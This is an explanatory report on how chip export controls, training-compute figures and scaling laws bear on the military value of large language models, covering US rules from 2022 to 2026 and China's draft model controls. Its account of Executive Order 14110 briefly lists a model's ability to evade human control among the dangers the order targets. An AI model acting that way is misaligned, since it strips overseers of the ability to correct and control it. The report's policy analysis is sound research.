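# Restricted computing power, large language models and military capability

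## What is the concern, and how does computing power come into it?

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. It can write, analyse, program and, with tools, carry out tasks. Developers train the strongest models on clusters of many thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced chips to China. One of its stated reasons is that a rival with enough of them could train models that make its armed forces stronger. The technology is dual-use, meaning that it has civilian and military uses. For example, the same chips can train a model for a bank's help desk or for military planners.

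In its 2024 submission to the US government, *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects the many feared uses named in the rules: military planning and logistics, surveillance, the design of weapons of mass destruction, autonomous combat systems, target recognition and cyber attacks. Language models are much more directly relevant to some of these uses than to others.

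### The argument in five links

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Restricted chips supply training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.
2. More training compute yields a more capable model.
3. The more capable model does militarily useful work better.
4. The model reaches the armed forces.
5. The forces turn it into an advantage over an opponent.

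All five links have to hold, so someone can accept four of them and still conclude that withholding chips has no military point. Doubts about the links also compound. If an analyst gives each link an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a one in three chance of holding (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

Critics dispute different links in the chain, so an answer to one may not answer another. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, dispute three. They question whether restricted chips control the supply of compute, because Chinese firms trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. They argue that scale is a poor guide to what a system can do in a given setting. They also doubt that military work needs large models, citing Ukraine's use of models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware.

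Supporters of export controls concede part of this. The CNAS submission, which calls for better enforcement of the controls, estimated that a cutting-edge general model needs thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, while a specialised model that classifies images or steers a robot needs tens to hundreds. Other critics question whether armed forces will adopt the models, or gain much if they do.

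### Training, inference and weights

A model starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters. Training feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The model weights are the learned numbers that result after trillions of tokens. Running the trained model to get answers or actions is called inference. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

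Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, which may be the most difficult fact for export policy to deal with. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 this way, under terms that exclude military uses, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, but those terms restrain only users who choose to follow them. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, nobody can effectively withdraw weights after release.

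This adds a condition that the five links leave out. The concern is sound only if chips are enough to start the chain, but a restriction works only if chips are also hard to do without. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that China cannot easily buy the newest training chips but can download and build on open-weight models that American laboratories trained on those chips. Anyone who does so starts at the third link.

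### How much computing a model takes

FLOP, short for floating-point operation, means one arithmetic step, and developers count training compute in FLOP. A simple approximation gets close to the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain where the six comes from in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many, which adds four more for a total of six.

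For DeepSeek-V3, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and two parameter counts: 671 billion in total, and 37 billion activated for each token. The model is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The smaller count is therefore the right one:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total count by mistake would give a figure eighteen times too high.

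The same calculation works for other models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the inputs for the two older models below, and DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives those for its newer model. For comparison, several American rules use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
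|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |

Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's and 50 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

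The time needed to perform these operations depends on the number and speed of a developer's chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that the main stage of training achieves 15 to 35 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, which is 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 25 percent, 2,000 H800s would take about eleven weeks to perform DeepSeek-V3's total and 32 years to perform Grok 4's. The number of chips a developer can run together therefore matters a great deal, and a handful of smuggled chips makes little difference to training the largest models.

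The formula undercounts because it covers one training run and leaves out the experiments that came before it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the gap in operations is probably smaller. For export policy, this means that a laboratory needs many more chips than its final run suggests, although a competitor that learns from others which ideas worked can skip some of the experiments.

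### What scaling laws predict

The belief that more compute yields a more capable model rests largely on scaling laws: regularities, found by experiment, in how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that, with enough data and a well-chosen model size, the error L followed a power of the compute C:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

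where C₀ is a constant that depends on the set-up. The exponent is very small. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. The next 11 percent takes ten times as much again. A developer whose first model cost $10 million would pay $100 million for one such improvement and $1 billion for the second, other things equal. Halving the error would take about a million times the compute.

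Later work changed the details. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because text is never fully predictable. They found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Developers with identical chips can therefore end up with quite different models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that the slope differs between experimental settings, and treats the law as a local empirical fit, not a universal theorem.

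The prediction error in these formulas measures how little probability the model gave, on average across a large sample of text, to the token that actually came next. It does not measure whether the model can draft a usable operations order or find a flaw in a radar's software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes "performance", a hard measure such as prediction error, from "capability", the kind of problem a model can solve in the real world. Capabilities may appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly.

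A model's prediction error can fall without a predictable improvement on specific tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 test tasks from an earlier study and finds that only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as prediction error fell. On the rest, results were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, went up and down, or stayed flat and then jumped. One common-sense test gave erratic results in one research group's set-up and followed a clean curve in another's. Many of the models were small by present standards and the tasks were academic, so the 39 percent does not carry over to military work, but the study gives no reason to expect military tasks to improve more predictably. Because some results jumped after staying flat, a task that looks out of reach at one scale may be achievable at the next.

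According to a review of the evidence in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), prediction error corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays the same, even when model size and design change. This helps a laboratory plan its next model, but it is much less useful for the comparison that matters for export policy, between American and Chinese models, because their training data differ.

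Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's developer pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers blame weaker methods. On this evidence, a hundredfold difference in compute should usually make a noticeable difference to what a model can do, but better data or engineering could easily offset a twofold one.

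### Compute after pre-training

Everything so far concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on two other things. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of pre-training scaling to 2018–2023, when OpenAI scaled up pre-training about a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. After that, leading laboratories shifted effort to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. For DeepSeek-V4, the company used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and acting as an agent, then used them to teach a single model.

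Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different curve from pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems solved with an S-curve, in which gains are slow at first, then fast, then level off at a plateau. If that is right, a country with fewer chips could come close to the plateau while a richer rival spends more and more on compute for very little gain. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the runs it observed fitted both an S-curve and a line that keeps rising each time compute is multiplied, so the data don't settle which is right.

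The other growing use is inference. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and more reasoning often improves the answer. Extra computing during inference can therefore replace some of the computing used in training. For example, DeepSeek's smaller V4 model activates 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for the larger one. With a larger reasoning budget, the smaller model achieves comparable results on reasoning tasks, though it still trails on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

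Inference uses computing power every time a model answers a question. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six in training, so DeepSeek-V3 would have to handle some 44 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as its pre-training. An intelligence cell with a few hundred analysts is unlikely to get near that, but a force running hundreds of thousands of software agents around the clock might. Commercial developers already run inference on a scale comparable to training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly, so the burden may ease.

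A chip shortage can therefore hurt an armed force by leaving it with a weaker model, or with a good model but too few chips to run enough copies of it.

### Gain compared with what?

Military uplift is the difference between what armed forces can do with a model and what they could do with the best alternative they would otherwise have. Its size depends on how good that alternative is.

AI developers use a similar idea for misuse by individuals. One safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) refers to uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and measures it with controlled trials in which only one group gets the model. The choice of comparison is contested. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* notes that most studies compare a model with internet search, and warns developers against comparing it only with other released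 models. Each release could then seem harmless compared with the last while the total danger grew. That worry is sensible for a company deciding whether to publish a model, but a government deciding whether to withhold chips has a different problem, because the rival already has whatever anyone has published.

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence unit can translate 1,000 intercepted messages a day by hand, 5,000 with a free open-weight model, and 5,500 with a model that only restricted chips could have produced. The uplift from language models is 4,500 messages a day, of which a chip restriction could prevent 500.

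Much writing on military AI does not make this subtraction. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot about military uses, examined what commercial cloud services could support, and concluded that summarising and generating text would directly help many applications. This is evidence for the link from capable models to useful work, but it provides little information about how much better a stronger model would do the job than a weaker one.

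Absolute capability is whether a force can do a thing at all, and relative capability is whether it is ahead of its rival. A chip restriction can fail on one and succeed on the other. Suppose that translating intercepts reliably takes a model that scores 50 on some scale, and that a restriction slows the rival's progress but not the home country's:

| | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
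|---|---|---|
| Home country's model | 80 | 80 |
| Rival's model | 70 | 55 |
| Can the rival translate intercepts? | Yes | Yes |
| Home country's lead | 10 | 25 |

The restriction achieved nothing in terms of absolute capability, since the rival reads the messages either way, but it more than doubled the lead in relative terms.

The task determines which verdict matters. Pilz and colleagues note that many applications have a ceiling, beyond which a better model adds almost nothing. Translation may be one of these, in which case a lead of 25 would matter little. They also note that a small edge can bring outsized rewards in direct competition. A race to find flaws in a network before its defenders repair them seems closer to direct competition.

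Officials and critics often judge chip restrictions by different tests. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, set a relative goal. He dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies and said that in advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Gupta and Reddie's objection is about absolute capability: adversaries can obtain dangerous capabilities without frontier-scale computing. Both positions can be right, because the same restrictions could preserve the US lead and still leave adversaries able to obtain those capabilities.

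Time also affects the two tests differently. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so a capability that a restriction puts out of reach one year may be cheap a few years later. The country with more chips benefits from the same savings and can use them to stay ahead until performance on the task can't improve any further.

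## Why have governments restricted computing power on military grounds?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022 and has revised the controls many times since. Most of its rules open with a statement of reasons, and these statements are the main public record of why the US government treats computing power as a military matter.

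### The official reasoning

The October 2022 controls, issued almost eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT, were not mainly about language models. BIS restated its original reasons a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It listed AI as one use of the chips, alongside "exascale" supercomputing (machines that perform at least 10^18 operations a second). BIS added that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of such weapons, and that China wants the models in order to surpass the United States and its allies militarily.

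In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to check their customers more carefully, in a rule called *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its background section contains the most direct official version of the argument about large models. BIS wrote that "large AI foundation models" can improve the design and execution of weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons and advanced conventional weapons. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and large language models are the best-known kind.) According to BIS, armed forces that use these models to help make decisions can gain in speed, accuracy, planning and logistics, and developing the models takes so much processing power that it requires advanced chips.

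This covers the first three links of the argument, from chips to capable models to useful military work. BIS says little about the fourth, how a model gets from a company to the armed forces, beyond stating China's intentions. It does not discuss whether the forces would turn the model into an advantage over an opponent. It also does not say how much faster or more accurate decisions would become, or compared with what, so the passage gives no estimate of military uplift.

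Besides military uses, BIS cites surveillance and repression as reasons for the controls, and the law behind them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, includes human rights among its purposes. Someone who doubts that language models help armies much could still support the controls on those grounds.

### What evidence the rules cite

The January 2025 rule cites the US intelligence community's February 2023 annual threat assessment as its source for China's military aims. The passage BIS quotes concerns China's growing AI and data-analysis capabilities, which BIS connects to surveillance and repression abroad. The rule's background section cites no evidence, whether from experiments, exercises or military use, for its claim that foundation models improve weapons or military decisions. The introduction to the 2023 rule makes a similar claim, also without a source.

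BIS is more specific about evasion, reporting "persistent efforts" to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It also mentions press and other public reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It says the controls have been effective but have not entirely prevented diversion, and gives no figures for either claim.

The law partly explains why the case is so thin. The 2018 Act requires BIS to control items that could contribute to military programmes that threaten the United States, so BIS doesn't have to show that an item has contributed, or how much. The Act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and hear objections before imposing it. BIS defends its haste in the 2023 rule, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

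One industry commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS to publish its policy justifications for controls on electronics and computers, or at least to show them to its technical advisory committees. BIS replied that it tries to share such background with the committees, particularly in closed sessions.

Officials may well have better evidence than they publish. BIS says that it relies partly on "other sources of information available to the U.S. Government", which presumably include classified intelligence that outsiders can't assess. The published texts are good evidence of what officials fear, but they do little to show that large models would strengthen an army in the ways described.

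### Why the controls cover all of China

The United States required licences for many sales to Chinese military users well before 2022. A narrower policy would have extended that requirement to AI chips without restricting sales to civilian buyers.

American officials usually justify the restrictions by citing military-civil fusion, a Chinese state policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between the civilian economy and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Xi Jinping has chaired a central commission on it since 2017. An exporter who sells to a Chinese cloud company or university therefore has little way of knowing whether the PLA will benefit, and the buyer may not know either at the time of the sale.

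Resellers make a narrow ban even harder to enforce, because a ban that covers only military buyers mainly stops those who buy under their own names. Advanced chips are small, valuable and interchangeable, and a trader can register a new company faster than the US Bureau of Industry and Security can add one to its list of restricted buyers.

Language models give governments a further reason to restrict computing power, one that would apply even if every civilian buyer were honest. A civilian company could lawfully import chips, train a model on them and publish the weights, which the PLA could then download. Screening chip buyers would not block this route, the easiest from a civilian data centre to an army, because no chip would have gone to a military user.

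Military-civil fusion shows that the Chinese state encourages transfers, but not that any particular chip or model reaches the PLA. A country-wide control also affects hospitals, retailers and students. In an October 2024 rule on data centres, BIS called AI "a quintessential dual-use technology" and described its promise for health care and education. BIS had also said in the 2023 rule that it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade.

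The same rule also extended the controls to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, in another country under an American arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), or in Macau, wherever the company operates. BIS (2026) repeated in guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to such companies.

### How BIS measures a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

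TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying each speed by its bit length makes them comparable. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

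In 2022 BIS required a licence for chips that reached 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had the H200's arithmetic speed but slower connections, so the rule did not cover it. BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training models as those that needed a licence. In October 2023 it dropped the connection test and set a lower threshold, starting at 1,600, for chips with high performance relative to their area.

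### From chips to models to remote use

Since then the object of regulation has shifted several times. The table gives the main steps.

| Date | Measure | What it covered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First BIS chip rule | Chips with a TPP of 4,800 and fast connections, sold to China | BIS tightened it in 2023 |
| October 2023 | Revised chip rule | Chips with a TPP of 4,800 whatever their connections, and some smaller chips | Still the basis of the controls |
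| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reports on models trained with over 10^26 FLOP | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Chip exports worldwide, and the weights of some closed models | BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| January 2025 | Due-diligence rule | Advanced chips that factories make for outside designers | BIS narrowed its exemptions in November 2026 |
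| January 2026 | H200 rule | Licence applications for H200-class chips for China | Opened case-by-case review |
| June 2026 | Order to Anthropic | Foreigners' use of two models | The Commerce Department withdrew it within weeks |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Data centres that rent out more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other embargoed countries | In force since 19 November |

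Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, regulated models themselves. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, can be used in many contexts, and is good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to be. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control. None of these involves military staff work such as planning or logistics.

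Nobody can measure these dangers before a model exists, so the order used training compute as a stand-in. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they did not need a licence. Critics consider this threshold a poor guide to danger.

BIS used the same number in export law in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. The control did not cover open-weight models, whose weights are already public. The rule also required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 countries and quotas for many others.

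Companies were due to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. At the same time, BIS separately warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies raises a "red flag" that the models may be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to the legal publisher Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS's military concern here was with the training itself, regardless of who owned the chips or where they were.

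### The H200 exception

In January 2026 BIS loosened one part of the controls. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to send H200-class chips to China and began to judge each application on its merits. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The conditions include:

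- Shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what US customers receive.
- The sales may not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- A laboratory in the United States, independent of the seller, must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the sale must comply with the bans on military uses and users.

BIS justified the change briefly, writing that the United States needs to keep its technological superiority and that the change would secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It did not explain how selling the chips would do that, and the background section leaves out the claims about weapons and military decisions that BIS had made a year earlier. The volume cap, however, fits the goal of relative advantage that Sullivan set in 2022. BIS says it wants to ensure that China's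 advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States.

This exception is hard to reconcile with the case for country-wide controls. If military-civil fusion makes it impossible to tell civilian buyers from military ones, a condition that excludes military buyers offers little protection. If screening does work, there is much less reason to restrict the whole country. A supporter could reasonably reply that the volume cap limits the damage when screening fails, but that argument relies on the quantity sold rather than on who the buyer is.

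Oddly, the exception also meant that a Chinese company could now apply for H200s to use in Shanghai with some hope of approval, while BIS still presumed that it would refuse an application for the same company's data centre in Malaysia.

### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted on finished models, asking Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited national security, according to an Associated Press report carried in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The department later lifted the restrictions. A weekly bulletin from a trade-promotion office in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), lists the ban in its issue of 22 June and the withdrawal in its issue of 6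 July, which calls the ban an export-control order.

The Diffusion Rule would have stopped companies from sending certain model weights abroad without a licence. The June order went further and covered people who only send questions to a model on Anthropic's own servers. The order lasted a few weeks at most, so it is better evidence of what the department thought it could do than of a settled policy.

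### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. This appeared to be legal, because BIS had earlier advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

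The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. BIS (2026) announced that remote arrangements in third countries must not circumvent existing restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, cited relative advantage, saying the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

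An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a combined total of more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as one. It also applies when an operator that already has the chips starts to use them this way. Operators that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

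BIS also began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement excludes American-owned recipients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for approved entities.

The rule applies whether or not the chips are for military use. It covers a Chinese retailer that rents enough chips for a shopping assistant just as it covers a defence contractor. It exempts only one civilian use, the "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. Language models generate text, so they remain restricted even when their purpose is commercial.

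It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals "contestable".

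The November rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States therefore no longer has a standing export control specifically for them, although the June order suggests it may still act against particular models.

### "Super intelligence"

Recent American documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". The BIS announcement of November 2026 refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", while the BIS rule of January 2026 referred to AI. Washington also wants its partners in the International Monetary Fund to adopt the term, a US Treasury official told Reuters, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026).

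The "SI chips" (for superintelligence) in these rules are the same chips in the same control categories as before, and Holland & Knight's "SI model weights" are what the Diffusion Rule called AI model weights. The rules do not use "superintelligence" in its usual sense of a system far more capable than any human.

### What 12 million TPP can do

At 15,824 TPP each, 12 million TPP comes to about 758 H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a very similar estimate, about 750 H100 or H200 chips, from the technology site TechCrunch. (The two chips have the same arithmetic speed and differ mainly in memory.)

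Suppose that a company trains a model on 758 H200s with 16-bit numbers, and that the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed:

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations would take 1.1 × 10^7 seconds, or 127 days. The same division gives the other times in the table.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H200s |
|---|---|---|
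| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| Threshold of Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |

The 40 percent figure is fairly generous, since it is above the range Denain and Wu assume. At 25 percent, the middle of that range, the DeepSeek-V3 run would take almost seven months and the 10^26 run 17 years. However, DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which could cut the times by up to half. The table also leaves out time lost to chip breakdowns and time spent on earlier experiments. Even with these adjustments, a customer just below the threshold could produce a model of late-2024 size within a year, but could not train a frontier model soon enough to be useful.

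WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much in a small order without a licence. But 758 chips is a lot for running a model. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to process one token. Even at 10 percent of peak speed, to allow for the inefficiency of generating text one token at a time, the chips could process about 90 billion tokens a day. That would be enough for about 9,000 software agents, assuming each uses 10 million tokens a day.

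The limit on linked data centres is also better suited to stopping people from training a large model abroad than from running one there. A training run across several sites needs them to exchange data constantly, which would probably make them "linked". But copies of a finished model can run in separate, unconnected data centres, each below the threshold.

If American customers bought a million H200s, the H200 exception's 50 percent cap would let BIS license up to 500,000 for China, about 660 times the quantity at which a foreign data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese customers. BIS could refuse those applications, and the buyers would have to meet its other conditions. But the difference in scale makes it hard to read the rules as one consistent judgement about how much computing power in Chinese hands is dangerous.

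### China's draft controls on models

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls, in a draft from two ministries that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 licence requirements. The United States mostly restricts the chips used to make models, while China, which has few advanced chips to withhold, proposed to restrict the models and the methods for making them. The ministries took comments until 15 November, with a final version to follow, but exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately.

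By ChinaTalk's account, a company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on some measure such as performance, usage or safety

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, in which the parameter test applies only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. If this account is correct, a developer might avoid the control by keeping such data out of its training set.

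The parameter test would affect Chinese companies sooner than the compute test. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October and that the largest stood at roughly 2 × 10^25. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Models can pass the parameter threshold well before the compute threshold because the mixture-of-experts design uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Judging by its name, one of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. By the usual formula for training compute, it would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, about twelve times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used.

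China's commerce ministry gave reporters its reasons for proposing export controls on AI, and the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reprinted its answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Its main example was AI that writes and mutates malicious code. The ministry said attackers could use such AI against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and that it could do great harm if non-state actors or "malicious entities" obtained it. The ministry also wanted to keep AI under human control, and said the measures target no particular country. According to the Associated Press, the draft would ban exports of AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence.

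The Chinese ministry also gives security reasons, but it mainly describes misuse by attackers, while BIS describes a rival state that wants a stronger army. The ministry gives no more evidence than BIS does of how much a large model would help them. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on frontier models have more to do with protecting intellectual property. The exemptions partly support this reading, because companies could still let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or a paid connection. Such access reveals little about how the model works but would still let an attacker use it.

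The draft also lets open-weight releases continue, because it excludes technology that is already public and the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases. If the final version keeps those terms, foreign armed forces will still be able to download Chinese models, just as the PLA can download American ones.

The ministry said it had drawn on international practice. The 10^26 figure appears to be an example, since the same figure is in Biden's order, the Diffusion Rule and a California law. Five weeks after China proposed the figure, BIS deleted it from American export rules, along with the control on model weights.

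## How far do chip restrictions hold a country's models back?

Four years of controls on China are the only large test of the argument's first two steps, that restricting chips reduces training compute and that less training compute makes models less capable. By current estimates, China has between a sixteenth and a sixth as much AI computing power as the United States, yet its best models are only about six to eight months behind. How much of that lag the controls caused is much harder to estimate.

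### How much computing power each country has

No government publishes a count of AI chips, so analysts estimate the number from sales, customs and company records. They usually count in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI cautions that this measure ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates what Chinese chips can do.

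The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises one that uses customs and production records to trace chips, including those China makes itself. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI assigns chips to the companies that bought them, which leaves out rented and smuggled ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an essay from a career advice non-profit, compares total computing power. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares all the chips installed in the United States with those Chinese firms can use anywhere in the world.

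| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by location | Computing power delivered since 2022 | US 72% of the world total, China about 10% |
| Epoch AI, by owner | Computing power owned at the end of 2025 | Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total |
| 80,000 Hours | Total AI computing power | US about 16 times China |
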